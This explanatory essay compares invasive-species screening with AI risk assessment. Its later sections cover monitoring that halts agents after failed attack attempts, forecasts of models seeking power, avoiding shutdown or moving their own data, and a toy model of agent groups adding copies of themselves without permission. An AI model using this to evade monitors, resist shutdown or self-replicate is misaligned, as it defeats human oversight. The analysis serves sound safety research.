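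Routes that share no steps can still depend on a common cause, the agent's ability. The assessor does not know exactly how able the agent is, and a more able agent would do better at everything. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 30 percent at every step or 70 percent at every step. The chance of completing a five-step route is then 8.5 percent (the average of 0.3⁵ and 0.7⁵), but using the average of 50 percent for each step gives only 3 percent. An assessor who enters a single best guess for each step will therefore underestimate the risk, even if every guess is right on average.

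These estimates also go out of date as AI systems improve. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month, with a human still closely involved. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. An improvement in general ability raises the chance of success at several steps at once, and these increases multiply. If the chance of success at each of five steps rises from 50 to 70 percent, the chance of completing the whole route rises from 3 to 17 percent.

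### When an agent can switch routes

The 47 percent figure is also based on the assumption that the agent tries each route from the beginning and abandons it at the first failure. A capable agent is more likely to keep its progress and look for another way past the obstacle, such as a second flaw if the first has been repaired.

Suppose there are still five steps but the agent has several ways to attempt each one, every way has a 50 percent chance, and a failure does not end the attack. With *m* ways per step, the chance of passing a step is 1 − 0.5ᵐ, and the chance of completing all five is

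(1 − 0.5ᵐ)⁵

| Ways to attempt each step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 75% | 24% |
| 3 | 88% | 51% |
| 4 | 94% | 72% |

With three ways to do each of the five steps, the agent has only 15 methods to try, yet it is more likely to succeed than with twenty separate routes, which contain 100 steps in total. The 15 methods can be combined into 3⁵, or 243, different routes, and the agent needs only one of them to work. An assessor who listed twenty of these routes would have described less than a tenth of them.

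The table assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. In practice, someone may notice it and stop the agent. Let *d* be the chance that a failure leads to this, and suppose that otherwise the agent can keep trying. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so the chance *q* of eventually passing a step satisfies

*q* = 0.5 + 0.5(1 − *d*)*q*, which gives *q* = 1 / (1 + *d*)

If every failure stops the agent, the chance of completing five steps is 3 percent again. If half of the failures do, it is 13 percent, and if only one in ten does, it is 62 percent. Monitoring can therefore matter more than making individual steps somewhat harder, and it can work against methods nobody listed, provided the failed attempts look suspicious.

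OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to do this. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), staff halt the process unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. A 30-minute limit may be short enough to stop a slow attack, but a fast agent could make many attempts in that time, and the formula would then be too optimistic.

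None of these figures account for the possibility that some steps might have only one method or that an agent might have no tendency to do harm, either of which would lower the risk. If the chance that the agent ever begins the first step is 1 percent, the 51 percent in the table falls to about half a percent. A low propensity could therefore offset a great deal of capability, but if a user tells the agent to carry out the attack, the risk depends on whether it refuses.

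### Starting from the system's properties

Engineers have long used *probabilistic risk assessment* to add up the risk from many possible routes to an accident. For a nuclear power station, they trace sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI systems, although these systems are not made up of separate parts with known failure rates.

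Their method starts with a taxonomy of what they call aspects of an AI system, which include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances. Assessors consider what hazards each aspect could create. They then trace the steps by which those hazards could harm society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

For each risk, assessors estimate likelihood and severity within broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there are too few past cases to calculate an exact probability. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. They use both theory and testing. To assess whether a system could access private data, for example, they use theory to list the possible kinds of attack and tests to see which ones work. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

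The taxonomy makes the method less dependent on dangers that people already worry about. Assessors have to consider every aspect on the list, including those that nobody has yet connected with harm, so they may find routes that a team starting from well-known scenarios would miss. The weed questionnaire has the same advantage, but it also lets an assessor add up the points without knowing what the plant will do. Assessors using Wisakanto and colleagues' method have to describe a route before they can estimate how likely it is, so the method improves the search for routes but still depends on finding them.

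If each probability band covers a factor of ten, the few largest risks mostly determine the total. One risk with a chance of 1 in 100 adds as much as a hundred risks with a chance of 1 in 10,000 each. Assessors who overlook one of the largest risks cannot make up for it by estimating the small ones carefully.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They point out that an AI system can create ways to fail that are not in the engineers' diagrams, and compare assessing one to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They recommend leaving ample margin in the estimates for risks that nobody can foresee, but they cannot derive the size of that margin from the routes they have listed.

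Jackson and colleagues start from a particular kind of attack. They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities influence one another. Each circle represents a quantity, each arrow shows that one quantity influences another, and a table for each circle gives its probabilities for every combination of influences. Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They break the effect of AI into parts that researchers can measure, such as how realistic the messages are, how well criminals can tailor them to each victim, how many they can send, and how much AI helps the defenders.

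A network can represent the dependence between steps, which is lost when their probabilities are simply multiplied. In the earlier example, the agent was equally likely to be a kind that succeeds at 30 percent of steps or a kind that succeeds at 70 percent. The network would show ability as a circle with arrows to all five steps. Before any test, the chance that the agent completes the last four steps is 12 percent. If it succeeds at the first step in a test, the chance that it is the more capable kind rises from 50 to 70 percent by Bayes' theorem, and the chance that it completes the other four rises to 17 percent. Success at one step is therefore a reason to worry about the others before anyone has tested them.

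| | Wisakanto and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A taxonomy of the system's properties | One kind of attack |
| Main estimate | A likelihood band and a severity band for each risk | Probabilities for linked variables |
| Breadth | Many kinds of harm | The attack in question |
| New evidence | Assessors revise the bands | The network recalculates the linked probabilities |
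| Unlisted routes | Assessors may find some while working through the taxonomy | The network has no variable for them |

A developer could combine the two methods by using a taxonomy to look for risks, then building a detailed network for each of the few largest. A network for phishing would probably be more accurate about phishing than a broad band, but no one could have used it to predict that a model would break into Hugging Face during a test.

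### Counterparts to the weed questions

A developer might be able to screen an AI system without working out its routes to harm, by filling in a form like the Australian one. Many of that form's 49 questions have some equivalent for AI systems, though often a loose one.

| Question about a plant | Closest question about an AI system | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Has it become a weed elsewhere? | Has this model already done harm in use? | **No counterpart** for a new model, which has no record |
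| Does it have weedy relatives? | What harm did earlier models from the same developer do? | Fair, but ability can jump between models |
| Has it had many chances to escape? | How widely have people used the earlier models, and with how much access? | Fair |
| Does the climate suit it? | Which tools, networks and accounts can it use? | Partial, because people can change its access later |
| Is it toxic or thorny? | Can it help to make weapons or break into computers? | Close |
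| Can it reproduce by seed or from fragments? | Can it copy itself to another computer and keep running? | Partial, because people make most of the copies |
| Do people spread it? | How many people will use it, and can anyone download it? | Close |
| Does it survive cutting and herbicide? | Can the developer shut down every copy? | Close, and the answer is no once outsiders can download the model |
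| Is it highly domesticated? | Has training made it follow instructions and avoid harm? | Weak, because training can fail in unfamiliar situations |
| How long does it take to produce seed? | – | **No counterpart**, because a model has no life cycle |
| Does it have natural enemies in the region? | – | **No counterpart**, unless one counts security software that people build and maintain |

The best matches are for harmful abilities and spread by people, and developers already have evidence on both. The matches for history and climate are poorer, which is unfortunate because those questions provided most of the predictive power in the Australian trial.

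The largest gap is invasion history, because a new AI model is like a species that nobody has moved before, and the record of earlier models is like a record of its relatives. That record might deserve more weight than the Australian form gives to weedy relatives, since one developer's successive models often share methods and training data. But OpenAI rated Sol as High and its later model Astra as Critical, so relying on Sol's record would have put Astra in the wrong category.

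Access to tools, like climate, determines whether an ability can have any effect. A model with no network connection cannot attack a distant computer, just as a tropical shrub cannot spread in Norway. But access can change much faster than climate. A user can give an agent a bank account in a few minutes, and an agent that is good at finding security flaws may obtain access that nobody intended. An assessor would need to record the AI system's current access and how easily it could change.

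Self-replication is the obvious AI counterpart to producing seeds. A tester can give an agent a computer and see whether it can obtain another one, copy itself there and start the copy. The EU's Code lists this ability among its sources of risk, but OpenAI keeps autonomous replication in a research category rather than among the three areas it tracks. Finding that a model cannot copy itself would be less reassuring than finding that a plant is sterile, because a company can still run a great many copies of the model, and the number of copies affects the risk independently of the model's ability to make them.

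A good AI form would also need questions that weed assessors don't have to ask. The most important are about propensity, which weed assessors can ignore because plants don't follow instructions or make plans. Two models with the same abilities and access may differ greatly in how often they go beyond what a user asked for.

Even with suitable questions, nobody would know how many points to give each answer. The Australian form's designers had data on 370 species to help choose its cut-off scores. There are far fewer families of advanced AI models, the models in each family are closely related, and severe harm has been rare. A developer could use an AI version of the form as a checklist, but any cut-off score would be untested.

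### General capability as a single trait

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a simpler kind of screening that involves no threat model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it in shared safety standards.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write *p*ᵢ for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*. Over *N* tokens,

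log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower figures mean better predictions. Pachocki would measure the base model, before the developer trains it further to follow instructions or solve problems.

One argument is that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. If so, new abilities that surprise a model's developers should tend to appear as prediction improves. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's estimate that more transformative abilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki adds, "I don't know what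 those capabilities will be," and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called a week later for labs to agree on successive limits of this kind, with safeguards required before each step up.

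A limit based on perplexity could apply to dangers that nobody has thought of, which an ordinary capability threshold cannot. But it has the same drawback as the weed questionnaires, which rate useful crops such as barley as high risk. Better prediction probably makes a model more useful for both medicine and cyberattacks, so perplexity can indicate when to be careful but cannot separate a safe model from a dangerous one of the same ability. The estimate of 0.68 to 0.7 is also extrapolated from recent progress, rather than based on a comparison of models that caused harm with models that did not.

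The measure is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the values of −ln *p*ᵢ add up to 1,000 for each. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.63. A limit of 0.7 would stop the second model and allow the first, though neither predicts better. Developers could avoid this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on which text to use.

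In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov describes a common objection, which is that models with the same perplexity will become more capable over time because of advances in later training. Such training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Pachocki would measure perplexity before this later training, so a limit based on perplexity could encourage developers to do more of it. Developers might also game the measure by training on text similar to the test passages, or by making the base model slightly worse and recovering the lost ability later.

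To estimate how much ability a limit would miss, Ivanov used an index combining many capability tests to examine reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or mixed text.

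If that holds for the leading companies, a fixed limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that the result would transfer, especially if a limit left later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Companies would then probably put more money and effort into both, so progress might slow by less than half.

Perplexity may still be better than the alternatives for some purposes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to the amount of computing power used in training. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power. A limit on computing power would miss those gains, while perplexity would reflect any that improve the base model's predictions.

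## How the number of releases changes the odds

Screening a species by its traits, or an AI system by its capabilities, estimates how dangerous it is, but the chance of harm also depends on how many times people release it. A nursery may sell a shrub once or ten thousand times, and a company may run the same AI model billions of times. Biologists call the number of releases of a species its propagule pressure. A propagule is anything that can grow into a mature organism, such as a seed, an egg or a larva.

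### The simplest model

The National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, written to help set limits for ballast water, starts from a single individual. Let *p* be the chance that one individual founds a lasting population, and *N* the number released. Each fails with probability 1 − *p*, so if their fates are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and

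P(establishment) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* = 1 percent and *N* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The average number of successes is one, but some batches of 100 produce two or more and others none. When *p* is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on the product *pN*, so a thousand individuals with a 0.1 percent chance each also give 63 percent.

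Individuals released together face the same local conditions, so their chances of success are rarely independent. Suppose that *p* is zero at half of all release sites and 2 percent at the others. The average is still 1 percent, but 100 individuals released at a random site establish a population only 43 percent of the time, and releasing more there cannot raise the chance above 50 percent.

### What past releases show

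Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, searched about 3,000 papers and found 56 studies that had tested whether larger releases establish more often. Results in individual studies ranged from strongly positive to negative. The average correlation was about 0.44, and it was positive in every subset of the data.

Eleven of the studies were experiments with usable raw data, in which researchers set up populations of different sizes and recorded which survived. Populations with ten times as many founders had about 11 times the odds of establishing (95 percent interval 7 to 18.5). For example, if ten founders have a 20 percent chance, 100 have about a 74 percent chance. Most of the change came between 10 and 100 individuals. *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success* shows a similar limit in a computer model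 of plant communities, where raising the number of arrivals to 100 a year produced no more successful invasions.

Some researchers dispute the effect. In 2019 Moulton and Cropper grouped 832 bird releases by size into 38 categories and found no relationship between size and success. They also suspected that the historical records were biased. If people released more birds after an early success, the successful species would have the largest totals even if the number released made no difference.

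Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues reanalysed the same releases in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* (2020). Some categories contained four releases and one contained 227, and the relationship was clear once the analysis accounted for this. They also cite earlier work showing that early success did not consistently lead to more releases, and that numbers matter even among birds released only once. Three of the four researchers also worked on the 2018 review, so this is not an independent check. The experiments are better evidence against the bias because the researchers chose the numbers in advance.

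The effect is much weaker in the bird data than in the experiments. After allowing for the type of bird and the location, ten times as many birds meant only about 2.6 times the odds. Many historical releases were probably in places where the birds would have died out however many were released.

Even so, Blackburn and colleagues report that the number of individuals released usually predicts establishment better than any other single variable. In one worldwide analysis of birds, the characteristics of the location together explained more, but none did alone. The number released probably predicts establishment well because every small population, whatever the species, faces the same dangers, such as a bad storm or a run of male offspring. The value of a trait depends more on the place, and a trait can help at one stage of an invasion and hinder at another, as seed size does in the protea family.

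The number released also confounds studies of traits. Suppose that *p* is 1 percent for both a bright finch and a dull one, but that people release 200 of the bright one and 20 of the dull one. The bright finch has an 87 percent chance of establishing and the dull one 18 percent, so a researcher who ignored the numbers would conclude that bright plumage helps birds to invade. The wildlife trade creates this problem on a large scale because it favours animals that breed quickly. It is then hard to tell whether these species succeed because they breed fast or because people release more of them.

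Differences between species can make the effect of release size look stronger or weaker than it is. Cassey and colleagues found that the effect was weaker in analyses that included other variables, partly because the number released can stand in for traits such as fecundity. People usually released game birds in large numbers, but these birds establish less often than others for a release of the same size. Grouping them with other birds therefore makes large releases look less successful than they are.

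Cassey and colleagues recommend cutting releases to single figures or zero, whatever the species. Single figures do not guarantee safety, since ten or fewer brown treesnakes were probably enough to overrun Guam. The evidence is also about whether a species becomes established, so it does not show how much harm the species will do afterwards.

### The Allee effect

In the simplest model, each extra individual improves the odds independently, but in many species individuals also help one another survive. In 1932 the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee and a colleague found that goldfish in water containing a toxic form of silver survived longer in a group than alone. Biologists now speak of an *Allee effect* when growth per individual rises with population size. It can arise because animals struggle to find mates in a sparse population, or because they hunt or defend themselves better in groups.

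When the effect is strong, a population below a critical size shrinks until it dies out, even in a good habitat. A common equation for this is

growth rate per individual = *r* × (*N* / *A* − 1) × (1 − *N* / *K*)

Here *A* is the critical size, *K* is the largest population that the habitat can support, and *r* sets the speed. With *r* = 0.1 a year, *A* = 50 and *K* = 500, the growth rate changes sign twice:

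| Population | Growth rate per individual, per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | −7.8% |
| 25 | −4.8% |
| 50 | 0 |
| 100 | +8.0% |
| 275 | +20.3% |
| 500 | 0 |

By chance, a population below the critical size can grow past it, and a larger one can die out. The National Academies therefore describe the chance of establishment with a curve, 1 − exp(−*αN*ᶜ), where exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets. When *c* is 1, this is the simplest model. When *c* is greater than 1, the curve is S-shaped, as it would be with an Allee effect. The table compares the two curves, with *α* chosen so that 100 individuals have the same chance in both.

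| Individuals released together | No Allee effect (*c* = 1) | Allee effect (*c* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 87% | 98% |

With an Allee effect, cutting a release from 100 individuals to 10 reduces the chance of establishment by a factor of more than 60, compared with about 6 without one. Splitting the 100 individuals into ten separate releases of 10 gives a combined chance of about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent for a single release. Spreading releases over several years also prevents one bad winter from killing every individual, an advantage this calculation leaves out.

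Allee effects are hard to demonstrate in the wild, and the National Academies call them elusive. One of the clearer examples comes from simulations based on laboratory experiments with water fleas. Without predators, the chance of establishment rose steeply from the first few individuals. When the researchers added midge larvae that eat water fleas, the chance followed an S-shaped curve instead. Each larva needs time to catch and eat its prey, so the larvae take a smaller share of a large population than of a small one. An Allee effect can therefore arise even if individuals do not help one another. It can also be weak or absent, as in the marbled crayfish, whose females reproduce without mating.

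A strong Allee effect makes early observations misleading. *Allee Effects, Propagule Pressure and the Probability of Establishment* (Drake and Lodge, 2006) suggests that the effect could explain why some species stay rare for years after people first notice them and then spread widely. *The spread of non-native species* (Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues) warns that this early rarity can create a false sense of containment, which ends when the population crosses the threshold.

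### Many individuals or many species

Propagule pressure concerns one species at a time. *Colonization pressure* is the number of species that people introduce to an area. Suppose that 10 percent of established species do serious harm, as in Ricciardi's data, and that each individual has a 1 percent chance of founding a population. Releasing 1,000 individuals of one species makes establishment almost certain, but the chance of serious harm is still only 10 percent. Releasing ten individuals of each of 100 species gives a 62 percent chance that at least one species establishes and does serious harm. With the Allee effect from the table above, that figure falls to about 9 percent, because groups of ten die out more often.

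These figures treat each species' harm as separate, a pattern Ricciardi calls ecological roulette. But invaders can make one another more harmful. In the Great Lakes, zebra and quagga mussels filter the water so thoroughly that light reaches the bottom and algae thrive there. When the algae rot, they use up the oxygen, and botulism bacteria multiply. The mussels take up the bacteria, an invasive fish called the round goby eats the mussels, and loons and other waterbirds die in their thousands after eating the gobies. The same invaders had lived together in Europe for decades with no recorded deaths of this kind, so checking their history there would not have revealed this route to harm.

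If such interactions are common, harm grows faster than the number of species. Ten species form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. Ricciardi acknowledges that the evidence is mixed and that one review found invaders more often offset each other's effects.

Running one AI model more often resembles higher propagule pressure, and releasing more kinds of model resembles higher colonization pressure. A million copies of one model share the same flaws, while each new model may bring a different one. The two kinds of pressure therefore call for different tests, because more runs of one model can reveal its rare behaviour but not how the next model will behave.

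### From a small test to a million runs

The establishment formula also applies to rare behaviour by an AI system. Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in a million runs and that the runs are independent.

| Number of runs | Chance that it happens at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A developer who tests the model 10,000 times will almost certainly miss the behaviour, even though users will almost certainly encounter it. A test with no failures sets only a weak upper limit on the failure rate. If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), which would mean 3,000 failures in a million runs.

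Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. Instead of only recording whether a query produced the behaviour, they estimated the chance that it would, which they call its *elicitation probability*. A query that the model refuses every time in an ordinary test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer. The method has four steps:

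1. Testers define a behaviour and collect perhaps 1,000 queries of the kind that users will send.
2. They estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer or by sampling many answers.
3. They convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest. Among the highest scores, the score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of how rare such a query is. The testers fit that line.
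4. They extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst query in 100,000 would be.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Because the line is straight, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, that factor is two thirds.

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source of the figure |
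|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

To find the chance of at least one dangerous answer among *n* queries, the testers use the establishment formula with a separate probability for each query:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This total can be high even if no single query is likely to work.

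Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72 percent of forecasts for the worst query were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with 72 percent of its forecasts too low.

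They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or move its own data elsewhere when answering multiple-choice questions under thousands of different standing instructions. The forecasts were again more accurate than the simpler method's, but a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

All these forecasts depend on later queries being of the same kind as the test queries. Attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and users find new tasks for a model, so real use may be more dangerous than forecast. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas a popular model receives billions. Testers do not need to know which query will cause a behaviour, but they must define the behaviour, so the method cannot estimate the risk of one nobody thought to measure.

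### When agents work together

The formula for a million runs treats each run as a separate attempt. Agents that share what they learn, as they did in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, may be able to do together what none could do alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, show that this could produce a strong Allee effect.

Their model describes a group of *N* agents that tries, without permission, to add more agents to itself. In each period of length *τ* the group makes one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds *κ* new agents for every existing one. Over the same period, a fraction *μ* of the agents is lost, for example because staff shut them down. On average,

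*τ* × d*N*/d*t* = *N* × [*κp*(*N*) − *μ*]

The group grows if *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*/*κ*, and shrinks if it is smaller. If the agents worked separately, each would have the same chance of success however many there were. The group would then grow at every size or shrink at every size, depending on how capable each agent was. With cooperation, the chance of success rises with the size of the group:

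*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N* / *N*₀)⁻ᵝ

Here *p*₀ is the success rate that testers measured with *N*₀ agents, and *β* is the *collaboration gain*. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2⁻ᵝ. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *μ*/*κ* gives the critical size:

critical size = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *μ*/*κ*)]^(1/*β*)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, growth requires 20 percent, and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The critical size is then

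16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035) = 16 × 28.9 ≈ 463

To turn the success rates into growth rates, suppose also that a success doubles the group (*κ* = 1) and that 20 percent of agents are lost each period (*μ* = 0.2).

| Agents | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average growth per period |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 64 | 14.3% | −5.7% |
| 256 | 18.3% | −1.7% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
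| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the group die out and might conclude that the model was safe. But 1,000 copies of the same model would multiply, even though each agent would be no more capable than those in the test.

A group below the critical size can still grow past it, because the equation describes only the average. A group of 300 agents shrinks on average, but it has about a 19 percent chance of success in the next period. One success would take it to about 540, above the critical size.

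### How far to trust the model

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and do not offer it as a forecast. Nobody has observed such a takeoff, and no field data show whether any existing group of agents is near a critical size. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the group grows.
- Each agent adds as much useful work as the last, and the agents can share it.
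- The share of agents lost does not depend on the size of the group.
- A success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group, and computing power does not run out.

The result depends heavily on what a success is assumed to add. If a success added a fixed 16 agents instead, a group of 463 would gain about three agents per period on average and lose about 93. Larger groups would shrink faster, and there would be no takeoff.

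The assumption about losses could be wrong in either direction. A large group may be easier to notice, which would raise the share lost. But if staff can investigate only a fixed number of alerts a day, they will stop a smaller share of a large group, which would lower the critical size. Midge larvae, in the same way, eat a smaller share of a large population of water fleas.

Crawley and Tanaka also tried other assumptions about teamwork. If useful work grows more slowly than the group, the critical size in one example rises from 463 to 1,714. If useful work levels off, the critical size in their example is 550. But when the collaboration gain is below about 0.026, every group shrinks, so there is no critical size. If agents in large groups interfere with each other's work, only groups of about 761 to 2,610 agents grow.

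The critical size is just as sensitive to the collaboration gain. Doubling the gain to 0.07 lowers the critical size to about 86, and halving it raises the critical size to about 13,400. The best public evidence on the gain's value comes from OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a computer security test. Crawley and Tanaka's estimates from those results range from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. In their example, this would put the critical size between about 90 and 1,800. Many other curves would fit the three points equally well, and the test did not measure whether agents could increase their own numbers.

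A direct test would run steadily larger groups on that task in an isolated environment and measure the success rate, the share of agents lost, and the number of agents each success adds. If the model is right, the logarithm of the failure rate should fall linearly with the logarithm of group size, with a slope of −*β*. If the success rate levels off below *μ*/*κ*, no group can sustain growth. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to run this test before deploying larger groups and to repeat it for each new generation of AI models.

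Such tests would be expensive. In the example, the success rate rises only from 10 to 14.3 percent between 16 and 64 agents, so testers would need about 900 attempts at each size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Developers already run much larger groups than they have publicly tested for this kind of risk. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, 625 times the largest group in its published security results.

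Until somebody makes those measurements, a developer could keep agents in small groups that cannot communicate. In the example, 960 agents working together would grow in number, while 60 separate groups of 16 would each tend to die out. Each small group still has a 10 percent chance of success per period, so the chance that at least one of the 60 succeeds is 99.8 percent. Separation would make a takeoff much less likely but would not prevent the first unauthorised success.

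## Estimating what is missing from the list

Adding up the chances of twenty listed routes to harm leaves out any route that nobody listed. Assessors often cover these with an "everything else" category, and psychologists have tested how well people estimate its probability.

### Out of sight, out of mind

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known tests in 1978. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, in this case for a car that won't start. They showed it to three groups of college students (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). One group saw the full tree, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The other two groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each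 branch. The researchers warned in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 of the 100 failures under "all other problems", and 39 under the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems". They put only about 16 there, double the figure for the full tree, and spread the other 30 or so over the battery, the fuel system and the engine.

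The experiment compared one group's estimates with another's, not with repair records, so strictly it measured inconsistency rather than error. The inconsistency was large, though. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

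Later researchers have mostly asked why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of causes that are missing from the page. They may be unsure what each branch covers, and file a missing cause under a branch that is still there. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. The remedy depends on the explanation, because asking people to think of more causes would help with the first but not much with the third.

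In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, but they still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

People are also too sure of their estimates. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges did. If each range had really had that chance, and the engineers' errors had been independent, the probability of seven misses would have been 1 in 128. An assessor who guesses how much margin to leave for unlisted routes will therefore probably leave too little.

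### How much the invasion records leave out

Invasion biologists can measure one kind of gap directly by counting how often a newly arrived species has never been recorded as alien anywhere before. Hanno Seebens and colleagues did this in *Global rise in emerging alien species results from increased accessibility of new source pools* (2018), using 45,984 first records, each marking the first sighting of one of 16,019 established species in a particular country or region. A quarter of the first records from 2000 to 2005 were of species that had not previously been recorded as alien anywhere.

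For those species, an assessor filling in the Australian questionnaire would have had no invasion history to use. The share varied a good deal between groups of organisms.

Seebens and colleagues then estimated how many potential invaders remain, using the same basic idea that fishery scientists use to estimate a stock from falling catches. Suppose that 100 new species establish in one decade and 80 in the next, with the same amount of trade. Removing 100 species from the pool of potential invaders cut the number that established by a fifth, so the pool must have held about 500 at first.

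Trade has grown, so the researchers allowed for the value of imports. Even then, trade with the traditional source regions could not explain how many new species kept appearing. The most likely explanation is that trade had reached new regions, whose species replenished the pool of potential invaders as earlier invasions depleted it. The researchers estimated that between 1 and 16 percent of all species on Earth, depending on the group, could become alien somewhere. That estimate would change if trade or climate change opened up more regions.

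All of these figures depend on someone having noticed and correctly identified the species. *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions* (Sun, Everts and colleagues) describes six kinds of uncertainty that hide part of what is happening.

| Kind of uncertainty | What stays hidden | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | An alien that people mistake for a native | An invading form of the common reed in North America, which shares its species name with native reeds |
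| Biogeographic | Where a species originally came from | Marine animals that ships moved around before anyone had mapped their ranges |
| Detection | A population that surveys miss | Asian carp near Chicago, which DNA in the water revealed and nets had not |
| Temporal | A harmful future for a species that is still rare | An alien that spreads only after the climate or land use changes |
| Impact | Damage that nobody has measured or traced to its cause | Changes to soil nutrients or to the spread of disease |
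| Regulatory | Species that the law leaves out | Rainbow trout, exempt despite being invasive in some places |

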